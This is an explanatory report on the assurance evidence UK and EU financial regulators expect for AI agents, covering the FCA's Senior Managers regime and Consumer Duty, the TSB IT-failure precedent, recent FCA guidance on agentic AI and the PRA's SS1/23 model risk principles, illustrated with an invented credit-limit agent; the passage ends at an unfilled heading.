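# What assurance evidence financial and data regulators will accept for deployed AI agents

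## What are AI agents, and who decides whether the evidence about them is good enough?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans a series of steps and carries them out through software tools, with limited human direction. Banks, insurers and investment firms in the UK and the European Union use agents mostly for internal work such as writing code, and a few firms have begun to let agents take decisions about customers. Regulators hold the firm responsible for what its agents do, but they have said much less about how a firm should prove that an agent is under control, or how much proof is enough. This proof, called assurance evidence, consists of the records, test results and reviews that a firm offers to show that a claim about a system is true.

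Most of the rules that apply to AI agents are older than the technology. UK financial regulators have consistently signalled that they will oversee AI through existing frameworks rather than a special AI rulebook, according to the law firm Covington's *UK financial services regulators approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026). The EU has a dedicated law, the AI Act, but The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) described uncertainty about how it would treat agents in finance. A firm with an agent therefore has to work out, one regime at a time, what rules written for people and statistical models require.

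### What an agent is made of

Four parts of an AI agent matter for evidence. The model is a language model, which reads and produces text, including instructions to other software. Tools are the functions it can call, such as looking up an account or changing a credit limit. Memory is whatever the system keeps from one step to the next, such as the case file so far. Permissions set which data and tools the agent may use, and up to what amount.

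A firm can change any one of these on its own, and the agent may then behave differently. So a good test result for the model is weak evidence about the agent. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) similarly argues that as models become more capable, assurance has to cover the data, the workflow and the accountable people as well as the model.

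In an invented example, a UK bank with an EU subsidiary uses an agent, built on a model the bank bought from a supplier, to handle 50,000 credit-card limit requests a month from customers of both companies. A cardholder uses the bank's app to ask for a limit of £5,000 instead of £2,000. The agent fetches income and transaction data, gets a score from the bank's existing credit-scoring model, and compares the customer's income with their spending. It decides most requests without staff involvement, changing the limit and writing to the customer, and refers the rest to a member of staff.

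The credit-scoring model in that story is much simpler to check. It takes a fixed list of inputs and returns a number, which another rule or a person turns into a decision. A chatbot is less predictable, but it only produces words. If it gives a customer wrong information about credit limits, the customer may be harmed, but the limit doesn't change. The agent is as unpredictable as the chatbot and can also change the account. Mills warns that language models may give different answers to similar questions, which is tolerable in drafting but hard to defend where a firm must show why it treated one customer differently from another.

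How much the agent does alone matters too. Mills sets out five levels of autonomy, each named after the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the fourth level, the AI prepares an action and a person authorises it. At the fifth, the AI acts within boundaries set in advance and a person monitors the results. The lending agent roughly fits both of these levels, since staff decide the requests it refers to them and only monitor the rest. Evidence that staff handle referrals carefully therefore doesn't show whether the agent handles the other requests well.

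### How far firms have gone

The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank ran with the FCA and published on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Only 105 completed the full survey, which had the detailed questions about agents.

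Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The breakdown by autonomy is more telling than the headline:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
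| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The categories overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. The first category is also too broad, since a system that helps a person decide is an agent only in a loose sense. Mills complains that the label "agent" now covers older rules-based workflows with little autonomy. For systems that act through tools, 46% is probably the better figure.

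Firms are also choosing fairly safe work for their agents. Productivity tools and coding agents were the most common types in the survey. For automated customer communications, 16% of firms used agents, and 34% either used them or planned to. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The invented lending agent approves customer outcomes, so it is ahead of most of the industry and its owner would have few precedents to copy.

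DIGIT reported that 94% of the firms in the full survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. These answers concern AI in general, including agents. Because a policy records only what a firm intends, the firms that did not report monitoring could presumably tell a supervisor little about how their AI had behaved last month. Reliance on suppliers complicates oversight further. Third-party systems made up 53% of those that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and 34% of respondents named limited transparency into external AI systems as a constraint on adopting them.

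The Bank and the FCA presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not as a comprehensive assessment. They also cautioned against direct comparison with earlier editions because the respondents and the scope had changed, so the rise in firms using AI from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026 is only a rough guide. The type of AI has also shifted. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reported that foundation models, the general-purpose models that include language models, accounted for 17% of use cases. In 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The two categories are not identical, but differences in definition seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The figures are also self-reported, and firms with more to report may have been more willing to fill in the long form.

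### A claim, some evidence and a judge

Assurance starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "The agent cannot raise a limit above £10,000 unless a member of staff agrees". A claim like "The agent is safe" is too vague to test. As evidence, the bank can offer the permission setting that blocks larger changes, the results of a test in which engineers tried to get round it, and a log of every limit the agent has changed. The judge is the person who decides whether this evidence supports the claim.

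Other claims are harder to establish. If the bank asserts that its agent treats customers in financial difficulty fairly, no setting can establish that. The bank would need months of data on what happened to those customers afterwards and an agreed idea of what fair treatment means. Scale adds to the problem, because an agent that gets 99.5% of its 50,000 monthly requests right still gives 250 customers a month a wrong decision. The bank can estimate this number statistically, but the judge must decide whether the bank may accept it.

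The bank judges the evidence first, through the staff who check models, the compliance team, the internal auditors and, in the end, the board. Their approval decides whether the agent goes live, but it does not bind anyone outside the bank.

In the UK the bank faces three outside authorities:

- The FCA regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets.
- The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.
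- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in every sector. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for a new body, the Information Commission, to take over its functions.

These regulators can all take an interest in the same log of declined requests, for different reasons. FCA staff would look for customers who suffered harm that the bank should have foreseen. A PRA supervisor would care more about whether errors in the agent's decisions were weakening the bank's loan book. The ICO would look closely at whether a person had any real part in the decision and whether the customer could contest it. Customers can also take individual complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and courts can overrule any of these bodies on what the law means.

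The subsidiary answers to another set of authorities. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking (EBA), insurance and pensions (EIOPA) and securities (ESMA), mostly write standards and guidelines. National authorities supervise most banks day to day, while the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area. National data protection authorities enforce data law and coordinate through the European Data Protection Board. Under the AI Act, national financial supervisors generally police banks' "high-risk" systems, the category with the strictest duties short of prohibition.

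### How much weight a document carries

These authorities publish a great deal, and a bank that treats all of it as law will waste effort, while one that treats none of it as law will get into trouble. The ranking runs roughly like this:

| Kind of document | UK examples | EU examples | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000; Data Protection Act 2018 | General Data Protection Regulation; Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA); AI Act | Binding |
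| Rules made under statute | FCA Handbook rules; PRA Rulebook | Technical standards that the European Commission adopts | Binding, and a breach can lead to a fine |
| Guidance | FCA guidance; PRA supervisory statements; ICO guidance | Guidelines from the EBA, EIOPA, ESMA and the European Data Protection Board | Not law in itself, but a bank needs a good reason to depart from it |
| Speeches, reviews, web pages and examples of practice | FCA speeches and examples of good and poor practice | Speeches, reports and opinions | No new duty, but a sign of what supervisors look for |

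Banks must make every effort to comply with EBA guidelines, and each national authority must declare whether it complies and, if it does not, explain why.

Almost everything the FCA has published about AI sits at the bottom of this table. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in a comparison of five bodies' output on AI in finance, summarised the FCA's position as applying existing rules and adding no new ones for AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and its trials with firms. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November, setting out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reported that those expectations rest on duties firms already have, and that the regulated business and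 its senior management remain accountable even where an outside company supplies the technology.

Some publications set no requirements. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, noted that an FCA web page of September 2026 on frontier AI and cyber resilience introduced no new rules, guidance or regulatory expectations. The Mills Review makes recommendations to the FCA, and Mills warns readers not to take its definitions as a fixed FCA position. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expects the main accountability and consumer rules to stay as they are, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

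The lower rows still matter. A firm that follows FCA guidance in the circumstances the guidance was written for can expect the FCA to treat it as having complied with the related rule. Examples of poor practice can count against a firm. The FCA can fine a bank only for breaching a rule, not for departing from an example, but a bank that did what the FCA had publicly criticised would struggle to argue that it had acted reasonably.

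### When the judging happens

Regulators do not usually approve agents before firms use them. The FCA and the PRA authorise firms and approve people for certain senior posts, and a bank can then start using a lending agent without asking permission. However, a bank does need the PRA's permission to use its own models to calculate the capital it must hold. The AI Act also requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes into use, although for credit scoring the system's provider carries out the assessment itself.

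Authorisation is therefore a test mainly for newcomers. An established bank is already authorised, and probably was years before it had any agents. Business Quarter gives the example of an application that starts by presenting financial information and later gains functions that bring it under regulation. Its developer would have to apply to the FCA, which directs such companies to its pre-application support.

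Supervised trials let a few firms find out early how the FCA views their evidence. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox offers computing power, data and AI tools for experiments, while its AI Live Testing scheme lets firms try systems in real conditions with regulatory support and oversight (FOW, 2026). The FCA (2025) planned two Live Testing cohorts of about five to ten firms each, a small number in a sector with tens of thousands of regulated firms, and promised an evaluation report after about twelve months. The main benefit of a trial is that a firm learns what FCA staff ask for. Taking part gives the firm no immunity if its agent later goes wrong.

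Ordinary supervision reaches many more firms. The Bank of England and the PRA have made AI a supervisory priority for 2026 and intend to pursue it through dialogue with firms, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). A supervisor asks for documents, questions managers and follows up on whatever looks weak. A bank may not know in advance which of its claims the supervisor will examine, so it has to keep evidence for all the important ones.

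Enforcement comes last, usually after customers have lost money. Suppose the lending agent spent six months raising limits for people who could not afford the debt, and handled 300,000 requests in that time. Investigators would want to know what the bank's managers knew and when, and under the UK's Senior Managers regime they could pursue a named individual as well as the bank. They would have to work from whatever logs, test results and review notes the bank had kept at the time.

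## What must a firm and its senior managers be able to show the FCA?

A bank whose agent deals with customers must be able to show the FCA that a named senior manager took reasonable steps to control the agent and that customers are getting good outcomes from it. The first obligation comes from the Senior Managers regime and the second from the Consumer Duty, both of which predate AI agents. In 2026, MPs pressed the FCA to explain how the two apply to AI and how much assurance is enough. The FCA has now explained fairly clearly what the evidence should cover, but much less clearly how much of it a bank needs.

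### How a senior manager becomes answerable for an agent

The Senior Managers regime began for banks in March 2016, after a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regime assigns responsibility in advance. When a bank appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief risk officer, it sends the regulators a statement of responsibilities setting out the areas that person manages. The bank must also keep a map showing how the statements fit together, so that someone is responsible for every part of the business.

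There is no senior management function for AI. Since 2024, the FCA's position has been that whoever is responsible for a business area is also responsible for any use of AI in it. At least three people could plausibly be responsible for the lending agent: the head of the credit-card business, the chief operations officer who runs the technology, and the chief risk officer who oversees the checking of models. The bank should settle in writing who is responsible for what. Useful statements would make the head of the credit-card business responsible for credit-limit decisions, including automated ones, and the chief operations officer responsible for keeping the system running and for switching it off.

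Once in post, the manager must follow conduct rules, including a duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is effectively controlled and complies with regulation. They may delegate only to an appropriate person and must oversee that person's work. An agent is not a person, so a manager probably cannot delegate to it. The manager delegates to the staff who run the agent and remains answerable for how well they run it.

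The duty of responsibility applies when the bank itself has broken a rule. To discipline a manager under it, the FCA must prove that:

1. the bank breached a regulatory requirement;
2. the person was a senior manager at the time;
3. the breach happened in an area for which that person was responsible;
4. the person did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

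The regulator must prove all four. In 2013 Parliament passed a law that would have required managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the requirement in 2016. Managers still have a strong interest in keeping evidence. If an investigator finds a breach and no sign that anybody questioned the agent's error rate, the regulator already has much of what it needs to prove the fourth point.

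Managers may need that proof for a long time, because the FCA has six years from learning of misconduct to begin proceedings against an individual. A language model can go out of service well within six years, so a manager may have to defend a decision about a system that nobody can run any more. The defence would then consist largely of old test results and notes explaining why the manager had accepted them.

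Parts of the regime are changing. *SMCR+ View* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reported in July that a bill before the House of Lords would remove the more prescriptive requirements from statute, but that a change of prime minister had made the bill's progress uncertain. The regulators' own amendments took effect in April and July.

### What counts as a reasonable step

Under its enforcement guidance, the FCA compares the manager with a competent person in the same post at the time, and says it will not apply hindsight. The guidance also lists factors the FCA will consider, and the table applies some of them to the lending agent.

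| Factor | What an investigator might look for |
|---|---|
| Care in considering the available information | Notes showing that the manager read the monthly error figures and followed up the odd ones |
| Understanding of the activities in their area | An accurate account, from the manager, of what the agent can do without staff |
| Delegation and oversight | Evidence that the team running the agent had the skills and time to do it, and reported back |
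| Response to known problems | The dates of the first warning, the decision and the fix |
| Knowledge of regulators' concerns | A comparison of the bank's controls with the practices the FCA has criticised |

Firms have objected most to the second of these. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports a complaint that it is unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. According to HCR Law, the FCA considers it reasonable to expect senior managers to understand these systems.

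The head of cards could control the lending agent quite well by knowing which decisions it takes alone, how often it gets them wrong, which customers suffer from the errors and how quickly staff can stop it. The bank can measure and record all of these. No bank manager could meet a standard of understanding that required tracing how a language model arrives at each sentence, but managers have always supervised people whose reasoning they could not inspect.

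*AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's reading of the FCA's position, says that firms risk enforcement if they do not treat AI decisions as business decisions subject to governance. It also says that the FCA regards data quality as a conduct risk, so firms should understand where training data came from, what its limitations are and whether performance is drifting. A bank that buys its model can do only part of this, because suppliers of language models rarely disclose their training data in full. The bank can still document the income and transaction data it gives the agent, which may matter more for a credit decision.

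### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's letter

The most useful precedent, which predates AI agents, is a failed IT migration at TSB, a UK bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform. The data transferred safely, but the platform failed immediately, disrupting branches, telephone banking and the app. TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and in December 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined it a total of £48.65 million.

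The PRA then fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 in April 2023, after a 30% discount for settling. It relied on a conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation, rather than on the duty of responsibility. The duty would have raised much the same question about whether he had done enough.

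TSB had outsourced the building and running of the platform to SABIS, a technology company in the same Spanish group, which in turn depended on many subcontractors. Before the launch, SABIS gave TSB written confirmation of its own readiness, based partly on what the subcontractors had told it. The PRA objected that Abarca accepted this assurance without enough investigation. Some of the subcontractors had described what they expected to have in place, without confirming that they had finished and tested the work. The PRA also found that TSB had not properly reassessed whether SABIS could do the job, even after the programme fell behind and TSB had to draw up a new plan.

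Abarca had written evidence from the supplier, the company best placed to know. The evidence was weak because the supplier was vouching for itself, and partly for others, about conditions that were not yet fully in place. A separate review, which TSB's board commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May, found that testers had run performance tests on only one of the platform's two data centres. A manager who had asked exactly what the supplier had tested, and in which configuration, might have found this out.

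The manager of the lending agent could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the model's supplier writes that its new version "has undergone extensive safety testing and is suitable for regulated industries". The bank cannot learn from this statement how the agent behaves with the bank's own tools, customers and credit policy. The manager would need to find out what the supplier tested and what problems it left unresolved, then have the bank's staff repeat the important tests on the whole agent. The manager would need to do this again if the supplier replaced the model.

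The case shows that a supplier's written confirmation, on its own, may not protect the manager who relied on it. It doesn't show how much checking a small agent needs, because Abarca was running one very large, visible programme that had already slipped, whereas a bank may have dozens of agents and few obvious warnings about any of them. The case is also a limited guide because Abarca settled, so no tribunal examined the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

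### What the Consumer Duty adds

An agent could harm customers even if the manager responsible for it took every reasonable step. The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, addresses that harm by requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA applies the Duty to products, price, customers' understanding and customer support.

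For the lending agent, evidence about the system is therefore not enough. The bank might prove that the agent followed its instructions in every case and still be in breach if those instructions led people into debt they could not afford. The FCA's consumer credit rules separately require a lender to make a reasonable assessment of creditworthiness before significantly raising a credit limit. Under the Consumer Duty, the bank also has to monitor what happens to customers after the decision. It would want to know how many fell into arrears over the next year, how many complained and why, and whether the customers it declined understood the reason.

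Firms must also look for groups of customers who do worse than others. Averages can hide these groups. Suppose the agent approves 30,000 requests in a month, and 1,000 of these come from customers who have told the bank about a serious illness. If 2% of the other customers fall into arrears within six months but 6% of this group do, the overall rate is 2.13%. A manager used to seeing 2% would probably not notice the difference.

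Outcome data is weaker as assurance because it arrives late. By the time arrears rise, the lending agent may have handled another 300,000 requests. The bank therefore also needs earlier signs, such as customers using all of a new limit within weeks. It also needs something to compare the agent with, since arrears may rise because of the economy. The requests that staff already decide are a poor comparison, because the agent refers the difficult ones to them. Sending staff a small random share of ordinary requests would give a fairer comparison, though it would take some extra time.

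In July 2026, the FCA reviewed how firms do this kind of monitoring. The review covered monitoring strategy, use of data and testing, and governance and culture, according to CMS's *FCA Review*. It was about outcomes in general, not AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) notes that the FCA wants a proportionate approach and will accept a shorter list of measures from smaller firms, as long as they can show how they find and deal with harm to customers. A bank with 50,000 requests a month would be unlikely to qualify for this allowance.

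The Duty again requires the bank to act reasonably, not to guarantee every customer a good outcome. An agent that gets 250 decisions wrong each month does not automatically put the bank in breach. The bank's position would be much worse if it had never counted the errors, or had counted them and done nothing. It must act on the harm it finds, with compensation where appropriate, and its board must review at least once a year whether customers are getting good outcomes. An FCA supervisor is likely to ask for the board's report among the first documents, so the report should cover the agent.

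### The MPs' request and the FCA's answer

By the end of 2025 many people accepted that these two sets of rules covered AI, but disagreed about whether firms could tell what the rules required. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which examines the work of the financial regulators, took evidence on this from the FCA. *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025), by another law firm, BCLP, described the regulators as trying to balance innovation against consumer protection and financial stability.

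In its January 2026 report, the Committee criticised the authorities for a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. It said the FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing consumer protection rules apply to firms' use of AI. The guidance should also cover accountability, including the level of assurance that the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported similar calls from lawyers that month for the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings.

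The FCA responded by promising further guidance, without new rules. It chose to publish examples of good and poor practice, a format it has also used in other areas of supervision. It collected views through an online survey called the AI Input Zone, and firms in the AI Live Testing scheme supplied some of the material. The law firm Ropes & Gray expected the publication to serve as the FCA's practical benchmark.

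Meanwhile Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, was studying how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The resulting Mills Review appeared in July, and Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) set it in the context of MPs' criticism of the regulators. Tamara Raoufi, a lawyer quoted in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, concluded from the review that firms should build in accountability and auditability from the start. If a firm does not record an agent's tool calls during its first six months, it cannot produce those records later.

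The Mills Review makes recommendations to the FCA, so it could not be the guidance that MPs had requested. On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech called *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. She confirmed that the FCA was incorporating the review's recommendations into its current work, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

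### The October examples

The examples of good and poor practice came out on the same day as the speech. According to LawFuel, they cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Early coverage focused on the failings. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, an article based on a media alert, listed weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, and said governance was lagging behind deployment. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, highlighted the danger of depending too much on suppliers.

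All of these could occur in the lending agent without anyone behaving recklessly:

- **Overreliance on a provider.** The bank's approval file contains the supplier's test scores and contract, but no results from the bank's own tests of the finished agent.
- **Unclear accountability.** The head of cards believes that the operations chief approved the agent's latest update, while the operations chief thinks it was a business decision.
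- **Weak oversight.** A committee receives a monthly report on the agent and its minutes never record a question.
- **Gaps in monitoring.** The bank tested the agent thoroughly before launch and has looked only at complaints since then.

In good practice, the bank would test the finished agent itself, name one person to approve updates, keep minutes of the committee's challenges and track outcomes monthly. Most banks already do these things for other important systems, but the Bank of England's survey suggests they have been slower to monitor their AI.

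Some lawyers warn of tougher supervision and enforcement over failings that the FCA detected at more than 200 companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. Lawyers who advise on enforcement have some interest in predicting it, and a supervisor usually asks for improvements before anyone opens an investigation. LawFuel also expects more scrutiny, and recommends that firms compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and prepare evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. This comparison takes little effort and is worth doing for a senior manager. If the agent later goes wrong, a dated note of the gaps and the plan for closing them would be good evidence of reasonable steps, as long as the bank carried out the plan.

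The FCA amended the page on 1 December, most likely to add material on agents. The day before, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA was outlining good and poor practice for firms and saying that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The timing fits, although the FCA may have made the two changes separately. For the lending agent, one such limit would be the £10,000 ceiling above which a member of staff has to agree.

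### The November page on agents

The FCA's page of 24 November dealt specifically with AI agents. It repeated that responsibility stays with the firm, and came closer than before to naming the contents of an evidence file. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create, and what controls are needed to manage the risks in real time and under stress.

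For the lending agent, the bank could show how autonomous the agent is by listing its tools and permissions and reporting the share of requests it decides alone. The risks would include unaffordable lending, unfair refusals and manipulation by outsiders. Control in real time means that a limit or an alert works while the agent is acting, so a quarterly review would not count. A bank might overlook what would happen under stress. If interest rates jumped and requests for credit doubled in a week, the agent's income and spending data would no longer reflect what people could afford, and referrals to staff would back up. The bank should know in advance whether it would slow the agent down or switch it off.

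The list is short and sensible, but it doesn't include a measure of how much description or testing is enough. A bank could describe its agent's autonomy in one page or a hundred, test its controls once or every night, and claim to understand both either way.

### When the customer sends an agent

The November page also covers the reverse case, where the bank must deal with a customer's agent. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the FCA's concern that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" and the protections consumers receive. A customer who tells a personal AI assistant to sort out their finances may not know which of its actions the FCA regulates.

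According to Albu, a firm should work out how it will establish whether it is dealing with an agent, what consents are in place, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by accepting them. The FCA has not told firms that they must accept either kind of payment.

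Customer consent is likely to be the hardest thing to show. Business Quarter reports that, in its advice to consumers, the FCA says a customer can approve each transaction or let the agent operate within limits set beforehand. Approving each transaction leaves a clear record every time. If the customer sets limits instead, the bank needs to know what they were at the time of the transaction, and they may be stored in another company's software.

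Suppose a customer asks a personal agent to "find me some cheaper credit", and the agent asks the bank to raise the customer's credit limit by £3,000 to £5,000. It has the right login and gives an income figure that it worked out from the customer's emails. The bank could find out whether the customer asked for this by sending a confirmation request through its own app before changing anything, and could include the income figure for the customer to check. It would then have evidence of consent that did not depend on records held by the agent's provider. This would be slightly less convenient for the customer, but that seems reasonable for an increase of this size.

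The bank has an even stronger reason to keep such evidence for payments. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the provider must prove that it authenticated the payment properly. A record that somebody used the customer's credentials does not necessarily prove that the customer agreed. This burden is heavier than any in the Senior Managers regime, where the regulator has to prove its case. Lawmakers wrote the payment regulations with thieves and careless customers in mind, and it isn't obvious how they apply to an agent that had permission to use the account but misunderstood what its owner wanted.

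Other regulators also have an interest here. Albu mentions a statement on personal AI agents that the FCA and the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum issued shortly before the November page appeared. The Forum's members are the FCA, the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. In the example, the ICO would be interested in the agent's reading of the customer's emails, and the competition authority in whether the agent favoured lenders that paid its developer. A joint statement makes firms less likely to get contradictory advice, but it does not change any regulator's powers. A bank would still have to satisfy each regulator separately about the same transaction.

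The FCA plans to update its page regularly and to hold an Agentic Policy Sprint, where technology providers, financial firms and policymakers will discuss how autonomous systems can fit into the market.

### Has the Committee got what it requested?

The FCA has a reasonable case for relying on principles. Nikhil Rathi, its chief executive, has argued that AI changes every few months, faster than any regulator can consult on a rule and bring it into force. A fixed standard would also suit only some agents. An accuracy of 99.5% might be fine for sorting post but very poor for deciding who gets credit. Firms with a numerical target also tend to stop once they reach it. The FCA has tried to reassure firms about punishment, too. The AI vendor Glacis quotes it as promising to "intervene in cases of egregious failures that are not dealt with", which implies some patience with firms that find and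 correct their own mistakes.

That reassurance may not help an individual manager much, because the manager would be relying on the future FCA to agree about what was egregious. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, believes that the October examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects, and that AI has exposed a gap in senior management accountability. His views appear in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), published a month after the examples. LawFuel is friendlier to the FCA but acknowledges that firms have struggled to apply the existing framework to AI in untested situations.

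The FCA's defence of its decision not to write AI-specific rules only partly answers the Committee, which asked for guidance on the existing rules. The FCA showed on 1 December that guidance can change as quickly as a web page, so the speed of AI development is a weak reason for leaving it vague. The FCA could describe a few typical cases, including one in which an agent changes credit limits, and explain which tests, records and reviews would have satisfied it in each. It would not have to set one accuracy rate for every agent.

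The FCA has considered several ways to be more specific. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* lists three it has consulted on: a prescribed responsibility for AI that a firm would have to give a senior manager, an addition to existing managers' statements of responsibilities, and guidance on how reasonable steps extend to AI. The first two would settle who is answerable for the lending agent, but only the third would help that person know when they had done enough. The third is also the closest to what the MPs wanted.

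The Committee has received most of what it requested on consumer protection, but much less on the assurance expected of senior managers. A competent compliance team could build a decent monitoring plan from the October examples, the July review of outcome monitoring and the November page. For senior managers, the FCA has named the subjects they must understand and some failings to avoid, but examples of what other firms did well or badly do not establish how much assurance is enough. Following those examples also does not give a firm the protection that following formal guidance would. The FCA could still fill this gap before the deadline at the end of December 2026, but a fuller answer seems more likely to come from the policy sprint or the first enforcement case.

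## Can an AI agent be validated under model risk rules?

A bank can apply most of the checks that the PRA expects for a model to an AI agent, but only if it treats the whole agent as the model and accepts that a few checks will stay incomplete. The FCA has told senior managers what they should understand about their agents, but has said much less about how to test them. The PRA describes testing in detail in its expectations on model risk, which is the risk of harm from a model's errors or from misuse of its results. It published them in May 2023, before banks commonly used agents, and many of the difficulties below result from that timing.

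### What SS1/23 covers

The PRA sets out the expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. The FCA has no equivalent. SS1/23 applies to UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms if they have permission to calculate their capital with their own models. It does not cover insurers, credit unions or UK branches of foreign banks. Banks without the permission may choose to follow it, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that the PRA has signalled it may extend the principles to more firms.

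If the bank in the example has this permission, SS1/23 covers all the models behind its business decisions, including those it buys, not just those that calculate capital. The bank must assess itself against five principles at least once a year, report the findings to its board and give them to the PRA on request.

| Principle | What the PRA expects | What the bank might hold for the lending agent |
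|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification and risk classification | A complete inventory, with a rating of each model's materiality and complexity | An entry giving the agent's purpose, known weaknesses and actual use |
| 2. Governance | A board that sets its appetite for model risk, and a senior manager responsible for the whole framework | A maximum error rate that the board has agreed to accept |
| 3. Development, implementation and use | Tests against stated criteria, and documents that an outside expert could follow | Test results for the finished agent, with its instructions, tools and permissions |
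| 4. Independent validation | Challenge from people who neither built the model nor own it | A report from validators who were free to recommend against launch |
| 5. Mitigants | Adjustments, restrictions and escalation when a model performs badly | A plan for lowering the agent's limits or withdrawing it |

The governance principle partly answers how much assurance is enough. The PRA expects the board to set thresholds for acceptable performance and a tolerance for errors, but does not set an error rate itself. If the board accepts wrong decisions in 0.5% of cases, an agent that gets 99.5% right only just passes. A supervisor may think that tolerance too generous, but it gives validators a figure to test against.

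The risk rating, or tier, determines how deeply the bank validates a model and how often it repeats the validation. The lending agent would get a high risk rating because it affects many customers, reads unstructured text and is hard to explain. Banks do not always follow their own rating policies. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides presented to 21 firms that October, describes firms whose policies rated every AI model as at least medium complexity but whose inventories listed some as low.

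### Is the model the language model or the whole agent?

The PRA defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into output, either of which can be qualitative. A language model easily fits this definition because it uses statistics to turn input text into output text. The whole agent fits too, because the definition includes systems.

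However, the PRA elsewhere in SS1/23 describes model outputs as estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections, and a higher credit limit is none of these. A bank could therefore argue that the agent is a business process containing two models, the language model and the credit-scoring model, and validate each separately.

Testing the language model and the scoring model separately would miss some of the most likely errors. Suppose a customer earns £2,400 a month and the language model passes this to the scoring model as weekly pay. The customer's annual income becomes £124,800 instead of £28,800. The scoring model then gives a score that would be correct for someone much richer. Validators who had tested the scoring model on clean data, and the language model on general reading tasks, might have passed both.

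Members of the AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic experts that the Bank of England and the FCA convene, have been working on the same problem. In February they discussed how SS1/23 applies to prompts (the instructions given to a language model) and to the software that retrieves documents for the model, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The Bank recorded that by June one of the group's workshops was proposing that firms manage risk for the "AI model system". Firms would test the whole system as well as its parts, because suppliers and staff can update the parts independently. These are members' views and not Bank policy, but they fit the wording of SS1/23 and suit the lending agent well. The bank using the agent could give it its own inventory entry, linked to the entries for the two models inside it.

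### Checking the design and the data

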